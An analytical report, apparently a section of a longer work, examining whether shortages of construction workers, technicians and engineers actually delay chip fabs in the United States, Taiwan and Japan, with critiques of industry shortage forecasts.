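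### Why the second fab took longer

In January 2024, weeks after the agreement, Liu postponed the second fab from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. He again cited a shortage of skilled workers, but this time also difficulties in securing US government funding.

The dates of the first three fabs help to separate these causes.

| Fab | Construction start | First equipment | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
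| First | April 2021 | December 2022 | Late 2024 |
| Second | By December 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (target) |
| Third | April 2025 | September 2027 (planned) | By 2030 (target) |

The second fab took about four years to reach the equipment stage, which the first had reached in 20 months. A lack of skills can't easily explain this, because Phoenix had more people with fab experience by then than when the first fab went up. TSMC more likely built slowly while it negotiated its subsidy, which the government finalized in November 2024, and waited to see how many customers wanted chips from Arizona. When AI demand surged, TSMC moved volume production up from 2028 to 2027, according to a Focus Taiwan report cited in a Construction Owners article. More overtime and larger crews may have made this possible, but TSMC probably wouldn't have chosen an earlier date if it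 couldn't find the workers.

The later stages fit Liu's original complaint better. The first fab took about two years from its first machines to volume production, or around 16 months counting from July 2023, when Liu said the critical phase was starting. The second fab is due to take less than a year. If it does, inexperience probably slowed the first installation, and the Arizona crews have since learned the work. The weak market of 2023 could also explain some of the difference.

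Permits also caused delays. TSMC started building the third fab within hours of receiving its permit, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*. It must have had a crew ready, so the permit was holding up construction at that point. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in January 2025 that every step in Arizona required a permit and that the process took at least twice as long as in Taiwan.

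Management probably also contributed to the delay. Tom's Hardware notes that TSMC had concentrated its most advanced fabs in Taiwan and lacked an equivalent of Intel's "Copy Exactly" program, which reproduces a working fab at other sites. TSMC's plant in Nanjing, China, opened with an older process that its engineers knew well. In Phoenix, the company attempted a nearly new process with unfamiliar contractors, regulators and unions, so its first schedule would probably have been too optimistic even with enough installers.

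By December 2026, no shortage of workers was visibly delaying TSMC's site. The company had just started the fifth phase, and the second fab was still on schedule for 2027. GeekRadar notes that customers will also have to qualify their designs on the new line. Hiring more pipefitters would not shorten that step.

### How much faster Taiwan builds

People often say that a fab takes twice as long to build in the United States as in Taiwan. The comparison comes from Exyte, a company that builds fabs, which puts the usual time at 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan.

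John VerWey found a much smaller gap in a 2021 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In an industry database of fabs built from 1990 to 2020, the time from the start of construction to the start of production averaged 736 days in the United States and 654 in Taiwan. But the American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918, or about 30 months, in the 2010s.

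Exyte's figures are more recent and probably describe larger and more complicated fabs. VerWey's average covers more projects, but it includes delays caused by a lack of customers as well as delays caused by difficult construction. For example, Intel started building Fab 42 in Arizona in 2011, left it without equipment for years, and began production only in 2020. Few companies built large fabs in America in the 2010s, so one or two such cases could easily add months to the average.

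The usual explanations for the gap are permits, working hours and experience. VerWey emphasized permits, but the count starts when construction does, so it excludes any time spent waiting for permission to build. Crews in Taiwan often work around the clock, which is rare at American sites. The crews in Taiwan also build one fab after another for the same customer, so they can work from less detailed drawings and make fewer mistakes.

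Two of these explanations, round-the-clock construction and experience, involve labor. Working around the clock takes two or three times as many people, and a region short of pipefitters can't staff a night shift. Experience is scarce wherever fab construction stops and starts. In *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, a CSET paper, Karsten and Koslosky (2026) warn that crews trained in the current boom may disperse if no new projects follow, as nuclear workers did. Phoenix is less exposed to this than most places because several more phases are planned there.

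Exyte's figure also suggests that TSMC's plan was unrealistic. The company allowed less than three years for its first Arizona fab, which took about three years and eight months. If 38 months is normal for an American fab, roughly half of the delay came from expecting to build faster than is usual there.

### The raid in Georgia

An immigration raid in September 2025 suddenly removed foreign installers from a US factory project. Federal agents detained 475 people at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building near Savannah, Georgia. More than 300 of them were South Koreans, many of whom worked for LG or its contractors and were there to set up the equipment. Most of the South Koreans flew home a week later.

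Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, said the raid would delay the plant by at least two to three months, because most of the people who could fill the positions were not in the United States. He made that forecast only days after the raid, and the investigation and the companies' worries about sending more staff would have slowed the work in any case. Still, the loss of a few hundred people was enough to delay a multibillion-dollar factory, and this evidence is more reliable than TSMC's because Hyundai could not have made up the departure of its installers.

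LG had used Korean teams on earlier plants, and much of the equipment came from Korean suppliers whose staff knew it best. Training Americans would have taken longer than flying in people who had already installed the same machines, so the raid doesn't show that Americans couldn't do the work.

US rules already allowed foreign business visitors to install, service and repair machinery bought abroad, but not to do ordinary construction work. In talks after the raid, the US government confirmed that South Koreans could do this equipment work on short-term business visas or under the visa waiver program. The US embassy in Seoul also set up a desk to help Korean companies with visas. These steps clarified the rules but didn't create a new visa for the hundreds of workers a large plant may need. Some of these workers' tasks fall between installation and construction.

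### Intel in Ohio and Samsung in Texas

Intel broke ground near Columbus, Ohio, in September 2022 and planned to open its first fab there in 2025. In February 2025 it postponed the opening to 2030 or 2031, saying it wanted to match construction to demand and spend carefully. It had lost almost $19 billion in 2024. In July 2025, Intel said it would slow the work further.

Karsten and Koslosky write that projects in Arizona and Ohio have reportedly faced delays and extra costs because of a lack of skilled tradespeople, especially electricians and pipefitters with cleanroom experience. But their paper was not about construction labor, and they relied on earlier reports. A lack of pipefitters might have delayed Intel's Ohio project by a few months, but it can't explain a delay of five years or more, during which Intel deliberately slowed construction.

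Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, was due to open in 2024. Samsung put up most of the building but delayed installing equipment, and Nikkei Asia reported in July 2025 that the company had too few customers for the fab. Later that month, Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips from Taylor, and Samsung began preparing the site for production again. This timing suggests that weak demand caused the delay, because the supply of electricians in Texas had not changed suddenly that month.

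Neither case shows that skilled workers were easy to find. A company that is waiting for customers is in no hurry to build, so a shortage of pipefitters or other skilled workers at its site would go unnoticed. TSMC is now a better test, because demand for its chips is so strong that any delay is costly.

### Counting graduates instead of workers

Forecasts describe a much larger shortage than any seen at these sites. *Chipping Away* (2023), by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics, projects that the chip industry will add 115,000 US jobs by 2030 and that 67,000 of them, or 58%, risk going unfilled. These jobs are in designing chips, manufacturing them and making chip equipment, so the forecast doesn't cover the electricians and pipefitters who build fabs.

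The 67,000 figure comes from a comparison of graduates and job openings across the whole economy. Each year, about 55,800 people graduate from relevant technician programs at American colleges, while employers have about 69,400 openings for such technicians. The study assumes that each opening requires one new graduate, so 20% of openings would go unfilled. A similar calculation gives a gap of 39% for engineers and computer scientists. The study applies these percentages to the chip industry's hiring.

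The 58% figure is misleading because it divides a shortfall across all technical hires by the number of new jobs alone. The study applied its gap rates to 238,000 technical hires, including replacements for 153,000 people who leave their jobs, and got a shortfall of 67,000. It then divided that shortfall by the 115,000 new jobs. As a share of all technical hires, the shortfall is 28%. If the same 28% applied to the 85,000 new technical jobs, about 24,000 of them would go unfilled.

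Counting graduates makes even less sense for technicians, who make up 26,400 of the missing workers. Karsten and Koslosky cite an estimate that 82% of technician-type jobs in US chip factories in 2022 required no more than a high school diploma. The 2023 study calls the assumption of one graduate per opening "imperfect" and mentions that employers can hire technicians straight from high school, but its calculation doesn't account for such hires.

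For engineers, the result depends on assuming that graduates' career choices never change. About 108,600 people a year earn relevant engineering degrees and stay in the country. The study assumes that only 38% of them, or 40,800, take engineering jobs, and that employers need 67,500. If the share rose to 62%, the gap would disappear. Higher salaries could cause some of this rise, but the model doesn't include salaries. Blank and Stigler made much the same complaint about the engineer shortage of the 1950s.

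The trade association that sponsored the study also had an interest in the result, since it asked Congress to fund training and let more foreign graduates stay. The argument for letting them stay is better supported than the headline number, because more than half of new engineering master's graduates and over 60% of new engineering PhDs at American universities are foreign citizens, and many leave the country.

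### Where the 157,000 comes from

The larger figure comes from the *National Landscape Analysis*, which the consulting firm McKinsey produced in July 2026. According to TechEd Magazine, McKinsey published it with the SEMI Foundation (the charitable arm of a chip industry association) and the National Network for Microelectronics Education, which the foundation runs. News reports sometimes list the US National Science Foundation as an author, probably because it funds the network.

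The analysis projects that the industry will need 189,000 more workers between 2026 and 2030: 104,000 engineers, 73,000 technicians and 12,000 computer scientists. It projects a supply of 62,000, leaving a shortage of 127,000. Quinn, in *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*, reports that federally funded training programs should add about 31,000 workers. Without them, the shortage would be about 158,000. The much-quoted 157,000, the high end of the published range, therefore seems to be the shortage if these programs trained nobody.

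McKinsey's *Closing the Semiconductor Talent Gap* (2024), an earlier version of the forecast, assumes that the number of graduates grows 2% a year, that 52% of engineering graduates enter engineering, and that 3% of those take chip jobs. It holds the 52% and 3% constant, however many jobs the industry offers. The 2026 analysis also uses a figure of about 3%, so its method is probably similar.

This leaves out most of the people the industry hires. McKinsey's *Reimagining labor to close the expanding US semiconductor talent gap* says that only about 1,500 engineers and 1,000 technicians join the industry each year. The 2023 study's 153,000 replacement hires over eight years come to about 19,000 a year. The two studies define the industry differently, but if both are roughly right, most new hires must be experienced workers from other industries or people without the expected degree.

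The 2026 analysis projects that Arizona will be short of 5,900 engineers and 4,200 technicians through 2030. According to Quinn, it also estimates that chip companies could close both gaps by hiring about 5% of the state's engineers in related fields and 2% of its technicians. Aerospace and defense companies would not welcome this, and the recruits would need training, but the problem is much more manageable than a national shortage of 157,000 suggests. *TSMC expansion strengthens Arizona's talent pull as advanced manufacturing shifts west* (Lee, 2026) cites local estimates that around 100,000 people are also moving to the state each year.

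McKinsey's analysis also draws on a survey in which 73% of chip employers reported significant difficulty hiring engineers, 48% technicians and 33% computer scientists. The higher figure for engineers fits the longer time it takes to train them. Like the AGC's survey of contractors, though, this survey doesn't measure how many jobs stayed empty.

The SEMI Foundation benefits from concern about a shortage. SEMI's *The National Network for Microelectronics Education* (2025) describes an initial $40 million federal award for the network and up to $160 million more over five years. The 2026 analysis recommends continuing this kind of funding.

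*Chip worker shortfall endangers US factory revival*, Bloomberg's account of the analysis (Eastland and Smillie), opens with a warning that the shortage could delay the construction of new plants. A lack of engineers and technicians could slow a plant's start-up and later output. But the 157,000 figure excludes construction trades, so it isn't evidence of a shortage of builders.

### Have running fabs lacked staff?

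Karsten and Koslosky cite an estimate that American chip manufacturing was short of about 13,000 workers in 2022, at the height of the last boom, including 7,000 engineers and 4,000 technicians. About 5% of engineering positions were empty. Vacancies at that level are a nuisance for factory managers, who have to rely on overtime, but there is little public evidence that American fabs turned away orders for lack of staff.

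Official figures in Amtec Staffing's *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026) show that employment in factories that make chips and other electronic components fell from about 401,000 in 2023 to 368,400 in March 2026. The category is broader than chips and excludes design companies. Still, the 2023 forecast was for the chip workforce to grow by 4.2% a year. Intel has since laid off tens of thousands of people worldwide, some of whom have the experience that new fabs need.

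Some people who trained for technician jobs have struggled to find one. More than 900 people completed a ten-day course that community colleges around Phoenix created with Intel and TSMC. According to Karsten and Koslosky, a sizable share of the graduates who answered a survey were still looking for work because employers had slowed their hiring. Entry-level jobs were evidently not going unfilled for lack of applicants, but a fab could still have been short of senior staff, since ten days of training doesn't make someone an experienced technician.

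TSMC's first Arizona fab is the most relevant case for AI chips. The share of usable chips it produces is comparable to that of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix. TSMC achieved this partly by bringing in experienced people. In 2024, about half of the site's roughly 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan, The New York Times reported.

That will be harder to repeat as the campus grows toward 18,000 employees. Companies at a CSET discussion in May 2025 were more worried about finding engineers with advanced degrees, many of whom need visas, than technicians, whom colleges can train fairly quickly. Chip companies have told the US government that an engineer new to the industry typically needs one to two years of further training. To open the second fab on time with American engineers, TSMC should already have hired most of them.

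## Is Taiwan running out of people to build and run fabs?

TSMC can still hire the people it needs in Taiwan, but the companies that build and supply its fabs are finding it harder. A serious labor shortage in Taiwan would matter more for AI than one in Arizona, because Taiwan makes nearly all leading-edge AI processors and does much of their advanced packaging. A lack of chips from Taiwan would hold back every AI developer at once.

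### Fewer births, and when they matter

Taiwan had 107,812 births in 2025, 20% fewer than in 2024 and 30% fewer than in 2021, according to national figures in TSMC's 2025 sustainability report. These children will finish university around 2047, so the latest drop in births will not affect chipmaking over the next two decades.

Births in Taiwan fell from about 305,000 in 2000 to 216,000 in 2004 and 167,000 in 2010. People born in 2004 are now old enough to graduate from university. The group born in 2010, which is almost a quarter smaller, will reach that age in 2032. After 2010, births recovered to around 200,000 a year until the mid-2010s, so the lasting decline in graduates should begin in the late 2030s. Official projections show the population aged 15 to 64 falling by more than half by 2070.

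TSMC hired more than 9,200 people worldwide in 2025. If it hired that many each year, all from a single birth year in Taiwan, it would need about 4% of the people born in 2004, 5.5% of those born in 2010 and 8.5% of those born in 2025. These figures overstate the share TSMC needs, because some of its hiring is abroad. But half of its staff have master's degrees, and far fewer people could fill those jobs.

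TSMC's C.C. Wei told shareholders in June that he feared a long-term shortage of engineers and technicians, according to Central News Agency's *TSMC Chairman Wei Zhejia Warns of Engineer Shortage* (2026). He said that TSMC employees have children at five times the national rate, and that this would still not be enough. The sustainability report implies a rate about four times as high, since TSMC's staff in Taiwan make up 0.54% of the population aged 20 to 64 and had 2.2% of the babies. Even that overstates the difference between TSMC employees and other people their age, because the employees are 36 on average and many people in the wider group are too old to have children.

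The government is trying to steer more young people toward chips. Taiwan wants to train 60,000 chip specialists by 2030 (Han, 2026, *Taiwan aims to train 60,000 IC specialists by 2030*). According to a forecast published by the government's planning agency, 國家發展委員會, chip design companies will need 2,620 to 3,997 more specialists a year from 2026 to 2028, or about 6% of their workforce. In the survey behind it, 80% of these companies said that talent was scarce. But the forecast gives no figures for new supply, so it can't show how large a shortage to expect, and it leaves out the people who run fabs.

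### What the vacancy counts measure

Most reports of a chip worker shortage in Taiwan rely on figures from 104 Job Bank, the island's best-known recruitment site. The figures are monthly averages of the number of positions advertised on the site by more than 1,700 chip companies, according to 104 Job Bank's *半導體人才白皮書* (2022), a white paper on chip talent. The white paper calls this number both "demand" and a "talent gap", although a position can be filled soon after it is advertised.

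| Period | Chip industry openings per month |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2021 | 25,162 |
| First quarter of 2022 | 35,167 |
| Second quarter of 2023 | 23,000 |
| May 2025 | 34,000 |
| September 2025 | 33,000 |
| 2026 | 47,000 |

The 2023 figure comes from Focus Taiwan's *Semiconductor-related job openings in Taiwan at 23,000 per month* (2023). ANI's *Taiwan's semiconductor talent shortage reaches 34,000 in May* (2025) presented the May 2025 count as a shortage, and the financial news site 鉅亨網 reported the September count.

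The 2026 average is more than 20% above the previous year's, according to Focus Taiwan's *Semiconductor firms boost hiring, broaden talent search* (2026). That implies an average of at most 39,000 openings in 2025, well above the counts for May and September. Either those two months were unusually low or 104 has changed what it counts, so the jump to 47,000 may overstate the growth in openings.

Openings fell by about a third between early 2022 and the spring of 2023. The number of young people in Taiwan hardly changed in those 15 months, but the world went from too few chips to too many, so the number of openings mainly follows the chip cycle. In the 2022 white paper, a recruiter from the memory maker Micron said they had not seen such fierce competition for staff in 15 years. That recruiter and one from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, both predicted three more years of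 shortage, but advertised openings dropped within a year.

An official survey suggests that the job sites' vacancy counts are too high. The labor ministry, 勞動部, has found roughly 250,000 vacancies in recent years across industry and services. If 104's count were comparable, the chip industry would have almost a fifth of those vacancies, though it employs only a few percent of workers. A rival site, 1111 Job Bank, puts the monthly "talent gap" in technology at 161,000, according to 三立新聞網's *科技業職缺年增12.6%！半導體製造工作機會數3年成長近5成*. That would be nearly two-thirds of all vacancies. Both companies sell recruitment advertising, so they benefit when talent seems scarce.

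Their data are more useful for showing trends and which jobs are in demand. Openings in chip manufacturing on 1111 Job Bank rose 24% in a year. In the 104 report, demand was shifting from fab operations toward support for factory construction, machinery assembly and yield improvement (raising the share of chips that work), as you would expect with so many plants being built.

In early 2022, the job site 104 counted 3.4 openings for every person looking for a chip job, compared with 1.6 across the whole job market. Pay increases that year fit a tight labor market, but hardly an emergency. Average pay in the chip industry rose only 4.7%, against 3.7% for all industries. Chip manufacturers raised pay by 6.7%, their largest increase in more than a decade.

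### TSMC's own staffing

TSMC's workforce grew 8% during 2025, from 83,825 to 90,557, and reached 91,353 by February 2026, according to the Chinese edition of its annual report. Almost nine in ten employees are in Taiwan. Turnover fell from 3.5% to 2.9%, so about 2,500 people left during 2025. A company running out of workers would normally struggle to grow that fast while losing so few people.

Engineers and other professionals accounted for most of the growth in staff. Their number rose by more than 4,200, or 10%, while the number of technicians rose by about 500, or 2%. Revenue grew 32% in the same year. Part of that came from higher prices and more expensive chips, but TSMC can increase its revenue without hiring at the same rate.

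New recruits have been harder to keep. In 2021, during the previous boom, 17.6% of them left, according to Asia Business Daily's *TSMC's Employee Turnover Rate Soared to 17.6% in 2021*, whose headline wrongly applies the figure to all employees. Industry sources told the Korean newspaper that TSMC wrote to ASML and other partners asking them not to hire its people. ASML's recruiter said in the 104 white paper that hiring from TSMC made no sense because TSMC is a customer. ASML looked instead at aircraft mechanics, graduates of less famous universities and Chinese speakers in Southeast Asia, but still needed 12 to 18 months to train each newcomer.

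TSMC now pays far more than most employers in Taiwan can offer. Its pay and benefits rose 21% in 2025 to an average of NT$4.33 million per employee worldwide, or US$136,000 according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. In its Taiwan fabs, new engineers with a master's degree earned an average of more than NT$2 million. Production workers averaged over NT$1.37 million, more than four times the minimum wage.

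This raise mostly reflects profits, though raises like it usually suggest that workers are scarce. Bonuses and profit sharing in Taiwan came to NT$206 billion, or about NT$2.6 million per employee, which is more than half of average pay. If AI spending collapsed, much of this money would disappear, and so would some of TSMC's advantage in hiring.

One sign of strain is that regulators fined TSMC three times in 2025 because employees had worked more overtime than the law allows. The fines totaled NT$1.3 million (about $41,000). But three cases among some 80,000 employees don't prove that the fabs are understaffed.

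TSMC could also recruit more widely. Foreigners made up 4.3% of its new hires in 2025, and its Taiwan fabs employed only 1,928 foreigners. Women are a third of its workforce. Micron raised the share of women among its new employees in Taiwan from 30% to 44% in three years, partly by dropping the assumption that equipment engineers should be men.

### Suppliers and packaging plants

Other companies have to compete with TSMC for workers. According to the 104 white paper, large and foreign-owned companies gave most of the 2022 raises, and small companies risked losing out. Chip packaging and testing companies paid 18% less than chip manufacturers, and the job they advertised most was operator or packer, which requires little training.

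Technicians and operators matter more now that advanced packaging limits the supply of AI processors. Advertised openings for them at technology companies rose 35% in a year, according to 1111 Job Bank data in 三立新聞網's *免高學歷年薪破80萬！半導體大廠急搶「這類基層」 近5成企業願加薪*. A large chip company had lowered its entry requirements and was offering an average of more than NT$800,000 a year, roughly 40% less than TSMC's production workers earn. Nearly half of employers were willing to raise pay.

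Employers are also asking for fewer qualifications. In September 2025, 58% of the chip industry's advertised operating, technical and maintenance jobs were open to graduates of any subject, as were 23% of research jobs. Someone with an unrelated degree can learn to run a packaging line in months, but learning to fix a chipmaking machine takes far longer.

Taiwan's traditional manufacturers complain that they can't hire or keep skilled workers while chips and AI servers boom. *Taiwan manufacturers put 78.9% of new investment into machines as hiring fails* (Shu, 2026) describes car parts makers that see the lack of workers as a lasting risk. As in Arrow's model, employers that can't match the highest offers are among the first to go without workers. Taiwan can lose many car parts jobs before it has to make fewer AI chips.

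### The people who build the fabs

Construction workers are harder to replace than packaging operators, and about half of those in Taiwan are 45 or older. Contractors' groups have claimed a shortage of more than 100,000 people in an industry that employs around 900,000. These groups want permission to hire more migrants, so their figure is best treated as a high estimate.

TSMC will build its 13 planned plants in Taiwan over several years, so their construction peaks won't all coincide, and some are smaller packaging plants. If a third were at their peak together, each with the 10,000 workers that Skanska's Yue gives for a large fab, they would need about 43,000 people, or 5% of the construction workforce. That is a large share for one customer but not an impossible one, though only some construction workers can install cleanrooms and gas lines.

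TSMC is concerned enough to help its builders recruit. In September 2026, it organized a job fair with 104 Job Bank at a university in Tainan, where 25 of its suppliers offered more than 2,200 jobs in central and southern Taiwan. The suppliers included the construction company 麗明營造 and the engineering contractor 洋基工程. Some construction and electromechanical jobs paid up to NT$85,000 a month, according to 三立新聞網's *相信魏哲家！台積電25家頂級供應商南下搶人 月薪上看8.5萬*. That maximum comes to NT$1.02 million a year before any year-end bonus, at least a quarter less than the average production worker inside the fab earns.

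Pay offered at another job fair makes the shortage of builders look milder. 黃 (2026), in *台積電、聯電、美光！AI浪潮帶動搶才熱 勞動部雲嘉南就博會最高薪100K*, reported that a steel contractor at a labor ministry event in Tainan in June offered tower crane operators up to NT$62,000 a month. A bus company at the same fair offered drivers up to NT$70,000. One advertisement is weak evidence, but a contractor whose project was stalled for lack of a crane operator would probably offer more than the bus company did.

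The government has let in more migrant construction workers. For years, contractors could bring them in mainly for large public works and major private investments. In June 2023, the government opened ordinary construction to them, with a limit of 8,000 workers that it later raised to 15,000. This helps chipmakers indirectly, because housebuilders with migrant workers have less need to compete for local ones, but it does little to increase the supply of welders qualified for ultrapure gas lines.

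The best-known recent delay at a TSMC site in Taiwan came in June 2024, when the company stopped work on its first advanced packaging plant in Chiayi because the crew had found what looked like archaeological remains, rather than because of a labor shortage. It moved on to the second building there in the meantime, which it could hardly have done if it had been short of builders.

### Experienced staff going abroad

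TSMC's new fabs in the United States, Japan and Germany need some of the same people who start up fabs in Taiwan. About 1,100 Taiwanese employees were working in Arizona in 2024, or 1.3% of the company's workforce. That is less than half the number who leave TSMC in a normal year. But these employees know how to bring a new line into production, and the company can't replace them with graduates.

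The demand will grow with the Arizona campus. If a quarter of its eventual 18,000 employees came from Taiwan, TSMC would have to send 4,500 people, nearly 6% of its present staff in Taiwan. Suppliers have to send people too. Focus Taiwan reports that the chip industry's job advertisements for the United States and Canada have increased greatly since 2025, although most overseas postings are still for other parts of Asia. The most common overseas postings are for semiconductor engineers, field application engineers and safety specialists. According to 104, the speed of expansion will depend partly on workers who can transfer technology between plants.

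So far, TSMC has expanded in both Taiwan and the United States. In January 2026, Wei said the company was speeding up its American expansion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC runs record profit in 2025* (2026). It was also building more in Taiwan than ever before. If TSMC lacked the experienced staff to do both, it would more likely have slowed one of them.

### The "five shortages" and TSMC's real limits

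Taiwanese manufacturers have complained for about a decade of "five shortages": land, water, power, labor and talent. The Chinese National Federation of Industries, their main association, popularized the phrase in its yearly list of demands to the government. "Labor" here means production and construction workers, and "talent" means engineers and other specialists. The phrase is a lobbying slogan that gives all five shortages equal weight, though they affect TSMC very differently.

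Land and water have already disrupted TSMC's plans. During the 2021 drought, the company solved its water problem within weeks by paying to have water trucked in. In 2023, residents objected to losing their land at a proposed site in Longtan, and TSMC couldn't buy it, so the company gave up on the site and had to look elsewhere.

TSMC's statements in 2026 give little sign that labor is holding it back. *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, the investment site StatementDog's account of the January earnings call, lists the cost of new overseas fabs, the start-up of 2-nanometer production, exchange rates, tariffs and component prices as risks, but doesn't mention workers. The omission is only weak evidence because summaries for investors concentrate on profit margins. TSMC's July remark that it foresaw no bottlenecks is also weak evidence.

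TSMC's production record is more persuasive. The company began making 2-nanometer chips in volume in late 2025, as planned. It more than doubled its advanced packaging capacity in 2024 and still couldn't fill every order. Customers were short of chips because demand had grown faster than TSMC expected when it decided how much to build. A new plant takes years, so hiring more people now would do little to make up for those decisions.

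TSMC could also afford to pay its builders much more. Giving 40,000 construction workers an extra NT$500,000 a year each would cost NT$20 billion, or 1.2% of the company's 2025 profit, and would raise the crane operator's pay by two-thirds. This would attract workers from housing and public works within months if contractors passed the money on. Training more people to equip a fab and start it up would take longer, and TSMC needs them in Taiwan, Arizona, Japan and Germany at the same time.

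## How does Japan build fabs and data centers with a shrinking construction workforce?

Builders finished Japan's two most urgent chip plants on schedule. They paid well above normal rates, worked through the night and recruited across the country. Even at their peaks, the two sites together needed well under 1% of Japan's construction workers. Some less urgent projects, such as hotels and city redevelopments, have been harder to build, and their owners have postponed or dropped them. The next round of chip production has also been delayed, but mostly for reasons other than a lack of builders.

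### Fewer workers, and older ones

Japan's construction industry employed 6.85 million people at its peak in 1997 and 4.78 million in 2025, according to the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism. The number of skilled site workers fell 35%, from 4.55 million to 2.96 million. In 2025, 36.6% of the workforce was 55 or older and 11.9% was under 30.

Aging explains only part of this decline. Nearly seven-eighths of the lost jobs had gone by 2010, when the industry was short of work. Figures from the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (国土交通省) show that construction spending halved from ¥84 trillion in fiscal 1992 to ¥42 trillion in fiscal 2010. The ministry expected it to recover to ¥73 trillion in fiscal 2024, with 5% fewer workers than in 2010. Much of that recovery is inflation, and the newer figures include renovation work that the older ones left out.

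Japan's construction workforce has stopped shrinking for now. Construction employment was 4.83 million in the first quarter of 2026, about 100,000 more than a year earlier, according to OECD data in FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* (2026).

Turner & Townsend, a consultancy that advises on building costs, calls labor the biggest constraint on Japanese construction and says wages have risen 23% since 2021. That is 4 to 5% a year, similar to the raises in American union contracts. The company's market data, however, show that general labor is in balance and that the shortage is in skilled trades, particularly the mechanical, electrical and plumbing specialists that fabs and data centers need.

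### The overtime cap

Since April 2024, Japanese law has limited construction overtime to 45 hours a month and 360 a year. Under a special agreement with their workers, employers can schedule up to 720 hours a year but must stay below 100 in any one month. The higher limit allows an average week of about 54 hours, so the cap mainly affects companies that relied on very long hours.

Before the cap took effect, a research institute in central Japan estimated that it would cut the industry's total working hours by 2.1%. *「2024年問題」その後の現在地* (大西, 2026) found that they fell only 0.7% in fiscal 2024, because employers hired more people, and rose again the next year. In Aichi, Gifu and Shizuoka, however, hiring did not make up for the shorter hours.

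In a fiscal 2025 survey of builders by Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (国土交通省), 97.5% of skilled workers averaged less than 45 hours of overtime a month, up 8.6 percentage points from a year earlier. Companies have a reason to report legal hours to the ministry, so the real improvement may be smaller.

The cap and the push for more days off have probably lengthened some projects. In a companion survey by Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, about 40% of clients thought that orders with long building times had become more common than before December 2024. In the ministry's survey of builders the previous year, trouble finding workers was a frequent reason for changing a project's schedule, though coordination with related work was the most common.

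Private projects have changed less than public ones. Of the builders that work mainly for public clients, 78.3% had adopted a schedule that closes the site eight days in every four weeks, compared with only 24.5% of those that work mainly for private clients, such as chipmakers and data center owners.

Contractors also have more power in bid negotiations. Chambers' *Construction Law 2026* (2026), a legal guide, reports that some refuse all client changes to their standard contract. The law limits each worker's hours but not the site's, so a client in a hurry can still pay a builder to hire more crews and work through the night.

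### The first Kumamoto fab

TSMC's Japanese venture, JASM, broke ground on its first fab in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu, in April 2022. The contractor, Kajima, finished the building about 20 months later, at the end of 2023. Mass production began in December 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *TSMC begins mass-producing chips at newly opened fab in Japan* (2024). The fab took 32 months to go from groundbreaking to mass production, compared with about 44 for TSMC's first Arizona fab.

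Kajima rushed to hire 7,000 workers from all over Japan for the TSMC site in Kumamoto. A manager at NowPlus, which supplies construction workers, told Taipei Times (2024) that a job normally paying ¥30,000 a day (about $200) paid ¥50,000 there. Recruiters also offered housing. Work went on day and night, and Kumamoto's governor said it felt as if every crane in Japan was there, the Daily Tribune reported.

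The extra pay was affordable. Paying all 7,000 workers another ¥20,000 a day for 600 days would have cost ¥84 billion (about $560 million), or 7% of the fab's cost of roughly $8 billion. The true figure must be lower because the crew was not always at its peak size. Japanese construction wages averaged about $13 an hour, so even a two-thirds raise would have left them slightly below Arizona's $24.

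By 2023 the site had too many workers. One told reporters that he would turn up and find nothing to do. Kajima's client evidently preferred paying some workers to wait over risking a delay, so the size of the peak crew is a poor guide to how many workers the job required.

Equipment installation depended on a smaller group of engineers, who worked four shifts a day under experienced TSMC staff from Taiwan. According to Electronics360, 400 employees came from Taiwan. Some Japanese workers quit despite the pay because the instructions and complicated procedures frustrated them.

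Kumamoto's success is weak evidence that Japanese builders are better than American ones. The fab makes 12- to 28-nanometer chips, an older and easier technology than Arizona's. The government paid about half the cost and acted quickly, and Sony, a partner with two decades of experience in the area, helped with permits, utilities and engineers. Most of the construction was finished before the overtime cap began.

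The host town, Kikuyo, has only 44,000 people. Its roads jammed, housing ran short, and some workers commuted for an hour each way. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news site, credits the fab with "double wage growth" in Kumamoto, and local builders had to compete with the rising wages.

### Why the second fab is late

TSMC planned to start building its second Kumamoto fab in the first quarter of 2025 and open it by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware (*TSMC's first new overseas fab in years begins to make chips*). TechNode (2025) did not report the start of construction until October 2025. Production is now due in December 2028.

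TSMC's C.C. Wei blamed the late start on traffic around the first fab. Thousands of construction workers' cars had added to that traffic, so it was indirectly a labor problem, but a different one from being unable to hire workers.

TSMC had intended to make 6- to 12-nanometer chips, but in February 2026 it switched to 3-nanometer chips because it expected more demand from AI. Japan's government approved the new plan in October, according to Newtalk新聞's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026). Planned output for the first phase is 6,000 wafers a month, down from 48,000, and any expansion depends on further subsidies. A redesign this large could easily explain the later opening.

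| Project | Construction start | Earlier target | Actual or current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto, first fab | April 2022 | Production in 2024 | December 2024 |
| Kumamoto, second fab | October 2025 | Production by end of 2027 | December 2028 |
| Rapidus pilot line | September 2023 | April 2025 | April 2025 |
| Rapidus AI chips | Same plant | October 2027 to March 2028 | April 2028 or later |

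### Rapidus: builders on time, chips late

Rapidus, a startup backed by the Japanese government, is trying to make 2-nanometer chips in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido. Kajima started building the Rapidus plant in September 2023 and had to get about half of it ready by December 2024, when the first chipmaking machines were due.

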